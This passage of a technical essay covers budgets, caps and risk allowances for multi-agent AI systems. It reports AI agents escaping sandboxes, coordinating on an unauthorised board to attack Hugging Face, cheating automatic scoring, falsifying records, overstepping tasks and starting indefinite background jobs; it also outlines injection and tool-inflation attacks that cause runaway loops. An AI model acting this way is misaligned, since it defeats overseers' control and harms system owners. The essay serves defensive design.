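The excess in that trial was 16,000 tokens, slightly more than a 15% reserve on the pipeline's 100,000-token budget. In a tree, several agents can exceed their shares at the same time. If 20 agents each overshot by 16,000 tokens, the total excess would be 320,000. Checking the maximum number of tokens a call could use before making it, as in the budget formula above, prevents most of this excess.

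Budgets can also prevent some successes. In another test by Ye and Tan, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. A budget and a cap of three rounds reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair solved 60.0% of the 70 problems without the limits and 52.9% with them. That difference could be chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of that size. The limited agents also received updates on their remaining budget, so the test doesn't show how much each measure saved.

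Dividing a budget among sub-agents limits the depth of a wide tree. Suppose each agent keeps 10% of its money and splits the rest equally among five sub-agents. From $100, each sub-agent at the first level receives $18, at the second $3.24, at the third $0.58 and at the fourth $0.10. If the code prevents agents with less than $0.50 from starting, the tree ends at the third level. However, if each agent passes 90% to a single sub-agent, the chain could reach 50 sub-agents.

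A fixed charge for each new agent limits the total in both cases. If starting an agent costs $0.50 and the code never refunds that charge, a shared budget of $100 allows at most 200 sub-agents over the whole run. The charge also helps make ten small sub-agents cost more than one larger one, which reflects the real cost of giving each of them its instructions.

All of these calculations fail if agents can copy the budget. A parent with $10 left might start three sub-agents and pass the number 10 to each, which lets them spend $30 in total. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), an earlier system called Token Budgets prevents this inside a single program by storing the budget as an object that code can hand over but can't duplicate.

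Budgets are harder to track when agents run on separate machines. Suppose a parent sends $3 to a sub-agent, the confirmation gets lost, and the parent sends the $3 again. The sub-agent could end up with $6. Giving each transfer a unique number lets the receiver recognise the repeat and ignore it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* also deals with machines that lose contact for a while. If a sub-agent stops responding, the parent must not spend the money again for that reason alone, since the sub-agent may still be working.

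### Why agents create too many

Models sometimes misjudge how many sub-agents a task needs. The programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its research system, whose early agents made errors such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries". Anthropic's main remedy was to improve the agents' instructions. Better instructions can reduce the number of sub-agents a model usually creates, but the model may still ignore them, so they don't replace a hard limit such as a fan-out limit of five, which would have blocked 45 of those 50 sub-agents.

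Instructions can also cause an agent to create too many sub-agents. Claude Code decides when to delegate partly from the description of each available sub-agent, and Anthropic advises users who want more delegation to include phrases like "use proactively" in the descriptions. A user who adds that phrase to every description may get many more sub-agents than the tasks need.

Some developers now train models to direct groups of sub-agents, often called swarms. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that receives a higher numerical reward. Some rewards can encourage a model to start agents it doesn't need.

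*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward for Kimi K2.5:

*r* = *r*<sub>perf</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub> *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> *r*<sub>finish</sub>

The term *r*<sub>perf</sub> rewards success on the task, *r*<sub>parallel</sub> rewards a real speed-up over working in sequence, and *r*<sub>finish</sub> rewards the model when all its sub-agents complete their work. The last term discourages the model from starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. During training, the developers gradually reduce the weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> to zero.

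Without the reduction, training could favour a less accurate method. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, parallel work earns a bonus of 0.2, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time on its own and 60% of the time with sub-agents. Working alone earns 0.7 points on average, while using sub-agents earns 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so training favours sub-agents. Once the bonus falls to zero, using sub-agents earns only 0.6, and training favours working alone. The bonus is useful early on because a model that never tries parallel work cannot learn when it helps. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so they cannot easily check how it affects the number of sub-agents.

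*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model called ParaManager to direct agents and tools. Its reward adds separate terms for the correct answer, the output format, diversity and efficiency. Part of the diversity term depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. A model can earn that part by making extra calls that do not improve the answer, but calls beyond the threshold earn nothing more, and the efficiency term takes length into account.

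The research system in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) learns from the final result alone. The developers measure the total work and the speed-up from running sub-agents in parallel, but neither affects the reward. This removes the direct incentive to start sub-agents, but it also means the model isn't penalised for wasted ones during training. If 50 sub-agents succeed slightly more often than five, the reward favours 50, even if a user would not pay ten times as much for the difference. A model trained this way therefore still needs limits in the surrounding code.

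Swarms had become very large by 2026. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that about 1,200 agents were involved in the evaluation during which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He argues that people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms.

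His figure of ten is an estimate, and the number of agents a person can supervise probably depends on the work. Code can check a thousand sub-agents' labels for a thousand entries much more easily than it can check ten agents' changes to a live service. The Hugging Face case also shows a limit of all the measures above. Those 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, so a cap on sub-agents would not have reduced their number. An organisation that launches many agents directly needs a cap and a budget for all of them together, as well as limits on each tree.

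## Why risk grows with the number of agents allowed to act

The caps in the previous section apply to all agents alike, which is the right way to limit cost. To limit risk, a developer also has to count how many agents are allowed to act.

Wang's distinction between assigning work and granting authority leads to two trees of agents. The sandbox tree grows as agents start sub-agents in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where controls outside the model prevent a specified harm. This tree uses up computing. The authority tree contains only the agents with permission to do something that could cause that harm, and it uses up an allowance of risk.

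The boundary between the trees depends on the harm the developer wants to prevent. To prevent wrong payments, the developer can let an agent draft a transfer in the sandbox and require authority only to execute it. If the harm is a leak of medical records, an agent may need authority even to read them, although reading changes nothing.

### If agents fail independently

Suppose each agent with authority to act causes serious harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* agents causes serious harm is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The same formula applies to a judge model that may err in each of *N* rounds.

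Suppose each agent with authority has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of causing serious harm in a run, a figure chosen only for illustration. A tree with a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3 has 156 agents, and if all of them have authority, the chance of serious harm is about 14%. At a depth of 5, there are 3,906 agents and the chance is about 98%. To keep the larger tree's risk below 1%, each agent would have to cause serious harm in no more than about one run in 390,000.

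If only 16 of the 156 agents in the smaller tree have authority, the risk falls from 14% to 1.6%. This reduction doesn't require a safer model, and the other 140 agents can still do all their work in the sandbox.

### The authority reproduction number

These figures take the number of agents as given. In a recursive system, it depends on how often an agent with authority leads to further agents with authority. Wang measures this with the authority reproduction number:

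*R* = *m* × *s*

Here *m* is the average number of candidates (sub-agents that start in the sandbox) that each agent with authority creates, and *s* is the chance that a candidate later receives authority. *R* works much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, which is the average number of people each patient infects. If each agent creates five candidates and one in ten receives authority, *R* = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

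To find the total risk, let *h* be the chance that a whole tree stays free of harm. The first agent must cause no harm, which has probability 1 − *p*. The tree below each sub-agent with authority must also stay free of harm, which has probability *h* for each of them. Suppose the number of those sub-agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of *R*. Then

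*h* = (1 − *p*) · e<sup>*R*(*h* − 1)</sup>

and the total risk is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the largest solution between 0 and 1. The table gives the total risk for three values of *R*, assuming five candidates per agent.

| *R* | Candidates that receive authority | Total risk at *p* = 0.1% | Total risk at *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 3 in 10 | 58.4% | 58.3% |

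When *R* is below 1, chains of authority tend to die out. The average number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1/(1 − *R*), or two at *R* = 0.5. The total risk is roughly *p*/(1 − *R*), so making each agent ten times safer reduces the total risk about tenfold.

At *R* = 1, each agent with authority creates, on average, one more agent with authority. Most trees still end after a few agents, but a small share grow very large, and most of the risk comes from those. If *p* is small and the number of new agents with authority that each one creates follows a Poisson distribution, the total risk is close to √(2*p*). At *p* = 0.1%, this gives 4.5%, just above the exact value of 4.4%. Because of the square root, halving the total risk requires cutting *p* to a quarter.

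Above *R* = 1, authority may keep spreading forever. At *R* = 1.5, it has a 42% chance of dying out by luck and a 58% chance of never dying out. If it never dies out, some agent eventually causes harm, however small *p* is, so making agents safer can't bring the total risk below about 58%. That requires lowering *R*. In Wang's own calculation, where *R* = 1.4, cutting *p* from 0.5% to 0.001% reduces the total risk only from 51.9% to 51.1%.

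The threshold applies to authority, so it doesn't restrict how widely agents search. An agent could create 30 candidates at a time and still keep *R* below 1 if fewer than one in 30 receives authority. The sandbox tree would then grow indefinitely unless the developer caps it separately.

Real trees stop growing, if only because of a depth limit. In a tree with a fixed depth, the total risk has no floor and approaches zero as *p* does, but it may still be large at a given *p*. With *R* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1%, the total risk is 2% at a depth of 5, 14% at a depth of 10 and 56% at a depth of 20. The 98% figure for 3,906 agents also comes from a tree with a depth of only 5, in which every agent passes authority to five others.

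The model assumes that all agents are alike and fail independently, and Wang offers it as a diagnostic, not a description of deployed systems. A developer can use logs to estimate *R* as the average number of sub-agents with authority created by each agent with authority. The average should leave out agents at the depth limit, because they can't create sub-agents and including them would make the estimate too low.

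### A risk allowance for the whole tree

An *R* below 1 limits the average size of the authority tree, but a single run can grow much larger than the average. Wang's remedy limits every run. The tree gets a fixed risk allowance, *δ*, such as a 1% chance of serious harm, and a component called the governor charges that allowance each time it grants authority. Wang calls this progressive risk vesting. It works as follows:

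1. All agents start in the sandbox, where they use computing but none of the risk allowance.
2. When an agent requests an action that could cause the harm, the governor applies fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations. It can reject the request at this point or ask a person to narrow it.
3. For the remaining requests, the governor needs a certificate, which is an upper limit on the chance that this action causes harm.
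4. If the certificate exceeds what is left of the allowance, the governor refuses the request or asks for a narrower one. Otherwise it deducts the amount and authorises one execution.

If a tree has an allowance of 1% and each deployment uses 0.2%, the tree can make at most five deployments, however many agents it contains. A refused request uses none of the allowance. A retry needs a new certificate and another deduction, because the first attempt may already have had an effect. A request that a person has approved still goes through the same steps in the governor. If an agent receives access for a period instead of a single action, the certificate has to cover everything the agent could do in that period.

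The proof that the total risk stays within *δ* is short. Let *H*<sub>*i*</sub> be the event that the *i*-th authorised action causes harm and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the amount charged for it. Then

P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(*H*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≤ E[Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>] ≤ *δ*

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The second step uses the certificates, each of which limits the chance of harm given everything known when the governor approved the action. Averaging over all possible runs, written as E, gives a limit on the overall chance. The last step holds because the governor never charges more than *δ* in any run. The argument works for any number of actions, including in a tree that never stops growing.

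The proof does not require failures to be independent. If five deployments at 0.2% each always fail together, the chance of any harm is 0.2%, so the 1% counted against the allowance is more than enough. The agents can also decide how to grow the tree as they go. The governor can divide the allowance among branches as long as no agent can copy its share, which is the same condition that applies to a budget of money.

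Wang counts agents against the allowance when they receive authority, not when they are created, because most candidates never receive any. In a simulation, a parent created several candidates of varying quality, scored them imperfectly and authorised only the one with the highest score. The allowance was 5%, and each agent that counted used one percentage point of it. When every candidate counted, the parent could create at most five. When only the authorised one counted, the parent did best by creating 14, and the average result, after a deduction for creating candidates, was 5.75% better. Wang chose all the numbers and assumed that unchosen candidates could do no harm, so the simulation doesn't show how much a real system would gain.

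The allowance can also help decide how many agents should receive authority. Wang treats this as an optimisation problem with limits on average risk and computing, and derives a price for each of the two. An agent should add another sub-agent with authority only if the value it adds, after computing costs, exceeds the price of the extra risk. Suppose the price is $5 per 0.1% of risk, each sub-agent with authority uses 0.1%, and the first three would add $10, $6 and $3 of value after computing costs. The agent should then create two. The rule holds only if each further sub-agent adds less value per unit of risk than the one before, and *R* stays below 1.

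### Why an average risk estimate isn't enough

The proof assumes that valid certificates are available. Wang doesn't show how to obtain them, which is the hardest part of putting the method into practice.

Wang gives an example of how a certificate based on average risk can fail. Half of all candidates are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2*r*. A monitor that reports *r* for every candidate is correct on average. But a parent agent may request authority mainly for the difficult or suspicious cases, and those may all come from the risky half. Each authorised action then has a true risk of 2*r*, twice the reported figure.

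If *r* is 0.1% and the allowance is 1%, the governor would approve ten actions at 0.1% each, but their true total risk would be about 2%. In a recursive tree, agents can filter in this way at every level. A certificate therefore has to account for the information the parent used to choose the candidate. A monitor with an excellent record on randomly chosen agents can still underestimate the risk of the agents that ask for authority.

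Small probabilities are also hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without any harm. The trials must resemble the requests that reach the governor, and a new model or a deliberate attack can make their results out of date.

Wang offers proofs and synthetic calculations but no tests on deployed agents. A developer without good certificates can still use the same structure with a simple cap, such as five deployments per run. This limits how often agents can act but does not quantify the risk.

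### What sub-agents inherit

The simplest way to give a sub-agent authority is to pass on whatever its parent has. In Wang's terms, *s* is then 1, so *R* equals *m*, the average number of sub-agents each agent starts. If that average is five, *R* is 5, and the floor is above 99% in the unlimited model with Poisson-distributed numbers of sub-agents. Inheritance can also pass the same bad instruction to many agents, so that they no longer fail independently.

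In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined what sub-agents receive when they start. A sub-agent may receive all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. It may exist for one task or keep running and hold its own conversation. It also has tools, and permissions to start, direct or stop other agents. Cai and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already taken over one agent and asked how far the damage could spread.

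They mainly tested OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the previous section, in an isolated installation. Most settings were the defaults, but they also turned on command-line access, which makes the results somewhat worse than a cautious user would face. They demonstrated four weaknesses:

- **Memory:** A main agent had a rule to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. A long-running sub-agent, created only to tell jokes about history, followed the same rule although nobody had given it one.
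- **Permissions:** A sub-agent could use almost all of its parent's tools whatever its task, and it ran commands that had nothing to do with its job.
- **Outdated information:** One agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe. Another then changed the file, and the record stayed as it was. In the same way, a sub-agent can keep following an instruction that its parent has since withdrawn.
- **Control over other agents:** A sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped another sub-agent that was tracking it, although it was not the other's parent.

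These weaknesses make each other worse. A malicious instruction can reach a sub-agent through its memory, make it use tools it never needed, and remain in the sub-agent after someone removes the instruction from the parent. It can also stop another agent whose job is to check for problems.

All of the weaknesses also appeared with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Cai and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software causes the weaknesses and that changing the model won't fix them. The experiments show that the weaknesses exist but don't measure how often they would lead to harm in ordinary use.

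Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better in some respects. Their sub-agents exist only for a task and start from a prompt written for their role, so they inherit less. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to missing features. Neither framework enforces a list of permitted tools for each role, and their sub-agents can work from outdated information.

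At the time of these tests, OpenClaw's default settings withheld only a few tools from sub-agents, including the one for starting further sub-agents. By September, the defaults let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, to a depth of five. If sub-agents still inherit as much as they did in the tests, a malicious instruction could now spread much further.

Cai and colleagues propose three defences, and for each weakness they explain how one of them would have blocked the demonstration:

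- **A registry of permissions:** The code records what each sub-agent may do when it starts, based on its role, and checks every action against that record. The record can't change later, parents can't grant permissions they lack, and a sub-agent can stop only the agents it created.
- **Selective memory:** The code labels each part of the parent's memory and passes on only the parts that the sub-agent's role allows. This depends on accurate labels, a problem that Cai and colleagues leave for future work.
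- **A log of changes:** When an agent changes a shared file or withdraws an instruction, the code adds an entry to a shared log, and other agents check the log before they act. An agent might ignore what it finds there, so it is safer for the surrounding code to make the check and block actions based on outdated information.

The Amazon system L3M already works this way for permissions. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a sub-agent never starts with permissions beyond its parent's and that no agent can grant itself permissions. Text that an agent reads can change what it attempts, but not what the code lets it do. They also note that a hijacked agent can still do damage within its permissions.

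A rule that no sub-agent may have more authority than its parent does not lower *R*, because every sub-agent can still receive all of its parent's authority. Suppose a parent can deploy code and passes that permission to all five of its sub-agents. This follows the rule, but six agents can now deploy code instead of one. To reduce the risk, the code has to start sub-agents with less authority than their parent and grant more only for a specific action.

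### A case where the agents were not independent

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began with a large set of tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Many of the supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

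OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

The agents did not decide independently whether to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that on 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. During this period, 533 agents were active on the board. If each had joined independently with a probability of 20%, about 107 would have taken part, and the chance of more than 480 doing so would be practically zero.

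The agents were likely to act alike because they had several things in common. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they shared a reason to look for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They also found each other through an internal service they all used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

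Wang's model allows for one kind of shared cause. Suppose there is a chance *γ* of a defect that leads to harm whenever it is present. The total risk is then

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × (the risk without the defect)

If *γ* is 1% and the risk without the defect is 0.2%, the total risk is about 1.2%. Making individual agents safer cannot reduce the total below 1%, even if *R* is far below 1.

Shared causes also change how many agents cause harm at once. Suppose 1,000 agents with authority each cause harm with probability 0.1%. If they fail independently, the chance of any harm is 63%, and the chance that ten or more agents cause harm is roughly one in ten million. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance of any harm is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 agents cause it. The average number of harmful agents is one in both cases. Assuming independence when failures are shared overstates the chance of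 any harm and greatly understates how many agents may cause it at once.

In the July incident, communication on the board probably also raised each agent's own risk. Agents shared discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the others. A fixed *p* can't represent this increase in each agent's risk.

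Authority also spread without anyone creating sub-agents. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, though none of them was its sub-agent. Agents also posted working credentials and files on the board, which gave other agents access that nobody had granted them.

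Wang's risk allowance requires a working sandbox and a governor that every action with outside effects must pass through, though it does not require independence. In July the agents escaped their isolation and reached the internet without permission. A governor can't count an action against the allowance if the action bypasses it. Once a sandbox fails, all the agents in it may join the authority tree at once, even if the developer meant only a few to have authority.

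The figures from these tests don't carry over directly to ordinary products, because the model was not meant for release, the tasks involved attacking software, and some agents could run for days. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its normal product set-up reduced such behaviour more than 100-fold. With 1,000 independent agents, a hundredfold reduction in *p*, from 0.1% to 0.001%, would lower the chance of any harm from 63% to 1%. The reduction would not remove the causes that agents share, so a rare failure could still involve many of them.

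The counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 agent records and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, because the records were too long for people to read in full. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7% of the records contained small falsifications by the agents, all of which appeared to be tests. Errors of this size could change the totals, but not enough to make the agents' behaviour look independent.

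Using several different models removes one shared cause but not the others. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a different, publicly available model, and they joined too. Separate sandboxes with no shared services probably protect better, because they make it harder for agents to find each other. If 10,000 agents share an isolated system and the isolation has a 1% chance of failing, the developer should plan for 10,000 agents getting out. Keeping passwords and live services away from that system limits what those agents could do.

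## How limits fail in real systems and how to find a missing one

A system can have several limits and still contain a loop that none of them stops. To find such loops, Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN, a program that analyses the source code of agent systems without running it. (IAL is short for infinite agentic loop.) It traces every path in the code that can lead back to its own start, including paths that run through a framework, such as one agent handing a task to another. It then checks three things about each path:

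1. whether it repeats something costly, such as a model call, or keeps adding to stored data, such as the message history
2. what decides whether it repeats, for example a fixed count, the model's output or an error
3. whether a hard limit covers the whole path

For the last check, IAL-SCAN determines which part of the code a limit applies to and whether the repetition happens inside that part. Searching a project for `max_turns` shows only that the developer set a limit somewhere. IAL-SCAN counts a limit as missing if the developer has disabled it or if the repeated path bypasses it.

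### Limits that miss the loop

LiteRAG, one of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, has a planner that prompts a model for a plan. If the code can't parse the model's output, it discards the error and prompts the model again. If the code parses the plan but rejects it, it sets the variable `success` back to false, which also leads to another prompt. The code doesn't count the attempts, so the planner keeps running as long as the model produces malformed or unacceptable plans.

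Suppose a developer notices the parsing problem and allows at most five attempts to get a readable plan. The planner still has no effective limit, because each rejected plan restarts the parsing loop with five new attempts and nothing limits the number of rejections.

The same thing happens when an evaluator reruns a whole agent until the result is good enough. A cap of 10 turns on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so the evaluator needs its own cap on reruns.

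A cap on an inner loop can keep the outer loop going. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds `max_turns`. If the surrounding code treats every error as temporary and retries, it starts a new run each time the cap is exceeded. The retry code has to recognise errors from limits and stop retrying when it gets one.

A limit can also miss a loop that runs inside what it counts as a single step. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, one function calls a model and, if the output is empty, adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of tries. The function appears to be a LangGraph node. If it is, a hundred retries use only one step of the recursion limit, because LangGraph counts steps between nodes.

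Bisheng, another open-source project, has a similar loop in the code that connects it to Moonshot AI's models. The code calls the model, and if the model requests a web search, it adds the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. The loop may call the model many times, but this appears as a single call to the program using the code. The code's `break` command exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests in one response, not the loop that calls the model.

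### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 public Python applications from GitHub, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed the alerts by hand and confirmed 68 missing limits in 47 projects.

| Loop without an effective limit | Number | Projects |
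|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents with no turn cap | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system as input | 7 | 2 |
| Reruns, delegation and evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the largest group, perhaps because developers think of them as error handling and don't look for a loop there. But some projects contained several retry loops, and when counted by project, uncapped conversations were more common than uncapped retries.

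The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the collection, which is a minimum rather than an estimate of how common missing limits are. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-SCAN with other methods only on the 264 projects where it had already found a candidate, and the other methods found seven more missing limits there. No second method checked the remaining 6,285 projects, so nobody knows how many loops without limits IAL-SCAN missed in them.

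By design, the search also covered only Python projects built with one of eight frameworks, and it left out agents that keep talking without making progress if the source code gives no sign of it. It counted a framework's default cap as a limit, so the 47 don't include projects that rely on one.

A reviewer can confirm from the code that nothing would stop the loop if the model kept requesting searches. But they would have to run the system to learn how often the model does that, and so whether the missing limit is likely to cause a runaway bill.

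In the six false alarms, an effective limit existed but was hard to find. Some workflows kept their counter outside the loop, and one agent relied on a default of three iterations. Developers can make such limits easier to check by setting them explicitly and close to the loop they cover.

Hou and colleagues also tried using general-purpose AI to find the missing limits. OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 and raised 140 alerts in total. A model that read the files one at a time found 23 and raised 183 alerts. Both had at most three minutes per project, and Codex ran out of time or failed with an error in 75 of the 264 projects. The comparison favours IAL-SCAN because the 68 include only loops that it had found. A coding agent with more time may do better, so a developer without a specialised tool could reasonably start by asking one.

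The language model that filtered IAL-SCAN's candidates was less consistent than the code analysis. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures. Someone checking a single project can skip this filter and read every candidate, since projects averaged only slightly more than one each.

### The $47,000 conversation

The most widely repeated story about a missing limit is about four agents that ran up a $47,000 bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes it in detail. A team at GetOnStack built the agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two kept exchanging these requests for 11 days before anybody noticed.

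The story comes from one engineer, whom Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* identifies as Teja Kusireddy. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that the account is partly promotional. Okodi was also building a monitoring product, and Anhaia's article advertises a guide to AI agents.

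The published costs don't add up to the headline figure:

| Week | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | $127 |
| 2 | $891 |
| 3 | $6,240 |
| 4 | $18,400 |
| Total | $25,658 |

Okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original post did not itemise. If the 11-day loop ended at the end of week 4, it began in the middle of week 3, so it would explain the highest costs but not the sevenfold increase in week 2.

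The retellings also disagree about whether the messages repeated. Anhaia describes one agent sending practically the same request on every cycle, and argues that a test for repeated inputs would have caught the loop on its second pass. In Okodi's reconstruction, every answer contains new material that leads to new questions, so a test for exact repeats would miss the loop. Okodi presents this as how such systems typically fail. Neither version is a reliable basis for choosing a repetition test, but a cap on exchanges or a budget would have stopped the agents in both.

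The failure is believable, whatever the bill was, because it takes only two agents answering each other without a hard limit. It would also get past most monitoring software, which checks whether a service is running and how quickly it responds. Two agents in a loop produce successful calls and well-formed messages, so a monitor has to track the number of exchanges or the cost of each task to detect the loop.

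ZenML describes another expensive failure that a message cap would not catch. Agents loaded entire sets of documentation with every request, so each request used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and the daily cost was $1,350 instead of $30. The number of requests was normal, so only a limit on tokens or money would have helped.

### The nine-day relay

The evidence is better for a much cheaper loop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with a small group of agents for two weeks and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agents used OpenClaw and ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, with email, file storage and the chat service Discord. Two of them, Ash and Flux, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

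The experiment began when the owner of Ash and Flux saw agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. This was a false alarm, because a user had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

They made four attempts, with a person who did not own the agents giving the instructions:

- **Watching for changes:** Ash had to check its files until nothing had changed. It found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped.
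- **Watching a file that each check alters:** Ash started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete.
- **Comparing notes:** Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of another copy of itself and began posting its source code. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
- **Relaying messages:** Ash and Flux each had to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later.

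The relay used about 60,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million, that is 12 cents, so even a budget of $1 would not have stopped it. A cap on exchanges or a deadline would have stopped it. Over the nine days, the agents also took on work nobody had asked for. They designed a protocol to coordinate with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

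The background programs are harder to limit than the relay because they kept running outside Ash's own loop. That loop ended normally after Ash started them, so under a cap on turns, the run would have looked short and successful. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version. The surrounding code therefore has to record every process and scheduled job an agent starts and give each one an expiry time.

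Another incident in the same study shows that a model's decision to stop may not end an interaction. During an argument with a researcher, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it answered again whenever somebody addressed it, because it could not block incoming messages and the code kept passing them to the model.

### A stop that disappeared

A full context window used to end a conversation. If a window holds 4,000 tokens and each message adds 200, it fills up after 20 messages. This kept many forgotten loops cheap, but it was an unreliable safeguard because a program could catch the error and start again.

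The same mistake costs far more with a larger window. At 200 tokens a message, a window of one million tokens holds 5,000 messages. By the formula for growing histories, the model would process about 2.5 billion input tokens before filling it, compared with 42,000 for the small window. At $2 per million tokens, the cost rises from 8 cents to about $5,000, although reusing computation on the unchanged history would reduce it considerably.

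Software that condenses an agent's history removes the stop. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each played their own copy of the video game Pokémon Red and shared a chat channel. The code periodically condensed each agent's history, and together the agents took 33,089 turns in about 36 hours.

Five of the nine stopped earlier because they reached their spending limits, which ranged from $4 to $240. Reaching a limit had little to do with finishing the game, which has eight gym badges. Six agents earned the first badge. The other three never left the starting region, even though every agent took at least 2,050 turns.

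Condensing the conversation history can also remove a stopping rule. If a user writes "give up after 20 failed attempts" early on, the summary may omit the instruction or the number of attempts so far. A counter in the surrounding code keeps its value no matter what happens to the history.

### Attacks that create endless work

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The category covers applications that let users cause excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, which can make the service unavailable to others or leave its owner with an unaffordable bill. A missing limit in an agent belongs in this category even if the agent starts looping by accident.

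An ordinary attempt to overload a service takes many requests, and a cap on requests per user blocks much of it. An agent with an unbounded loop can do similar damage in response to one request. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the code and can only supply normal input, such as a document, a support ticket or a web address. Such input can be enough to keep a loop running. If the loop continues whenever the model requests a tool or a parser reports an error, text that influences the model or the parser also influences whether the loop ends.

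Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which malicious instructions placed in an agent's input caused endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%. A developer can't rely on newer models to resist such instructions, though they may do so more often. The nine-day relay required no disguised instructions, because the two agents complied with an open request from someone who was not their owner.

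A test for repeated actions stops only the crudest attacks, while a hard limit also stops those that lead the agent to change its wording or search terms on every pass.

Attackers can also inflate a chain of tool calls. A malicious tool or website might return only part of the result each time, with a pointer to the next part, so that every call looks useful. Suppose a task normally takes 5 calls, the cap is 50, and each call adds 500 tokens to the history. The model reads 7,500 input tokens over 5 calls but 637,500 over 50, which is 85 times as many. A generous call cap limits the damage but still allows a lot of it, so a token budget based on the task's normal token use gives better protection.

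IAL-SCAN does not help against malicious tools, because Hou and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. The developer can reduce this risk by setting a timeout and a maximum result length for every tool, and a separate cap on calls to any outside service.

In a contagious attack, a harmful message keeps an agent from doing useful work and leads it to pass the message on to other agents. A cap on each agent's replies does not contain the spread well, because every newly reached agent has its own allowance, as does every new sub-agent in a growing tree.

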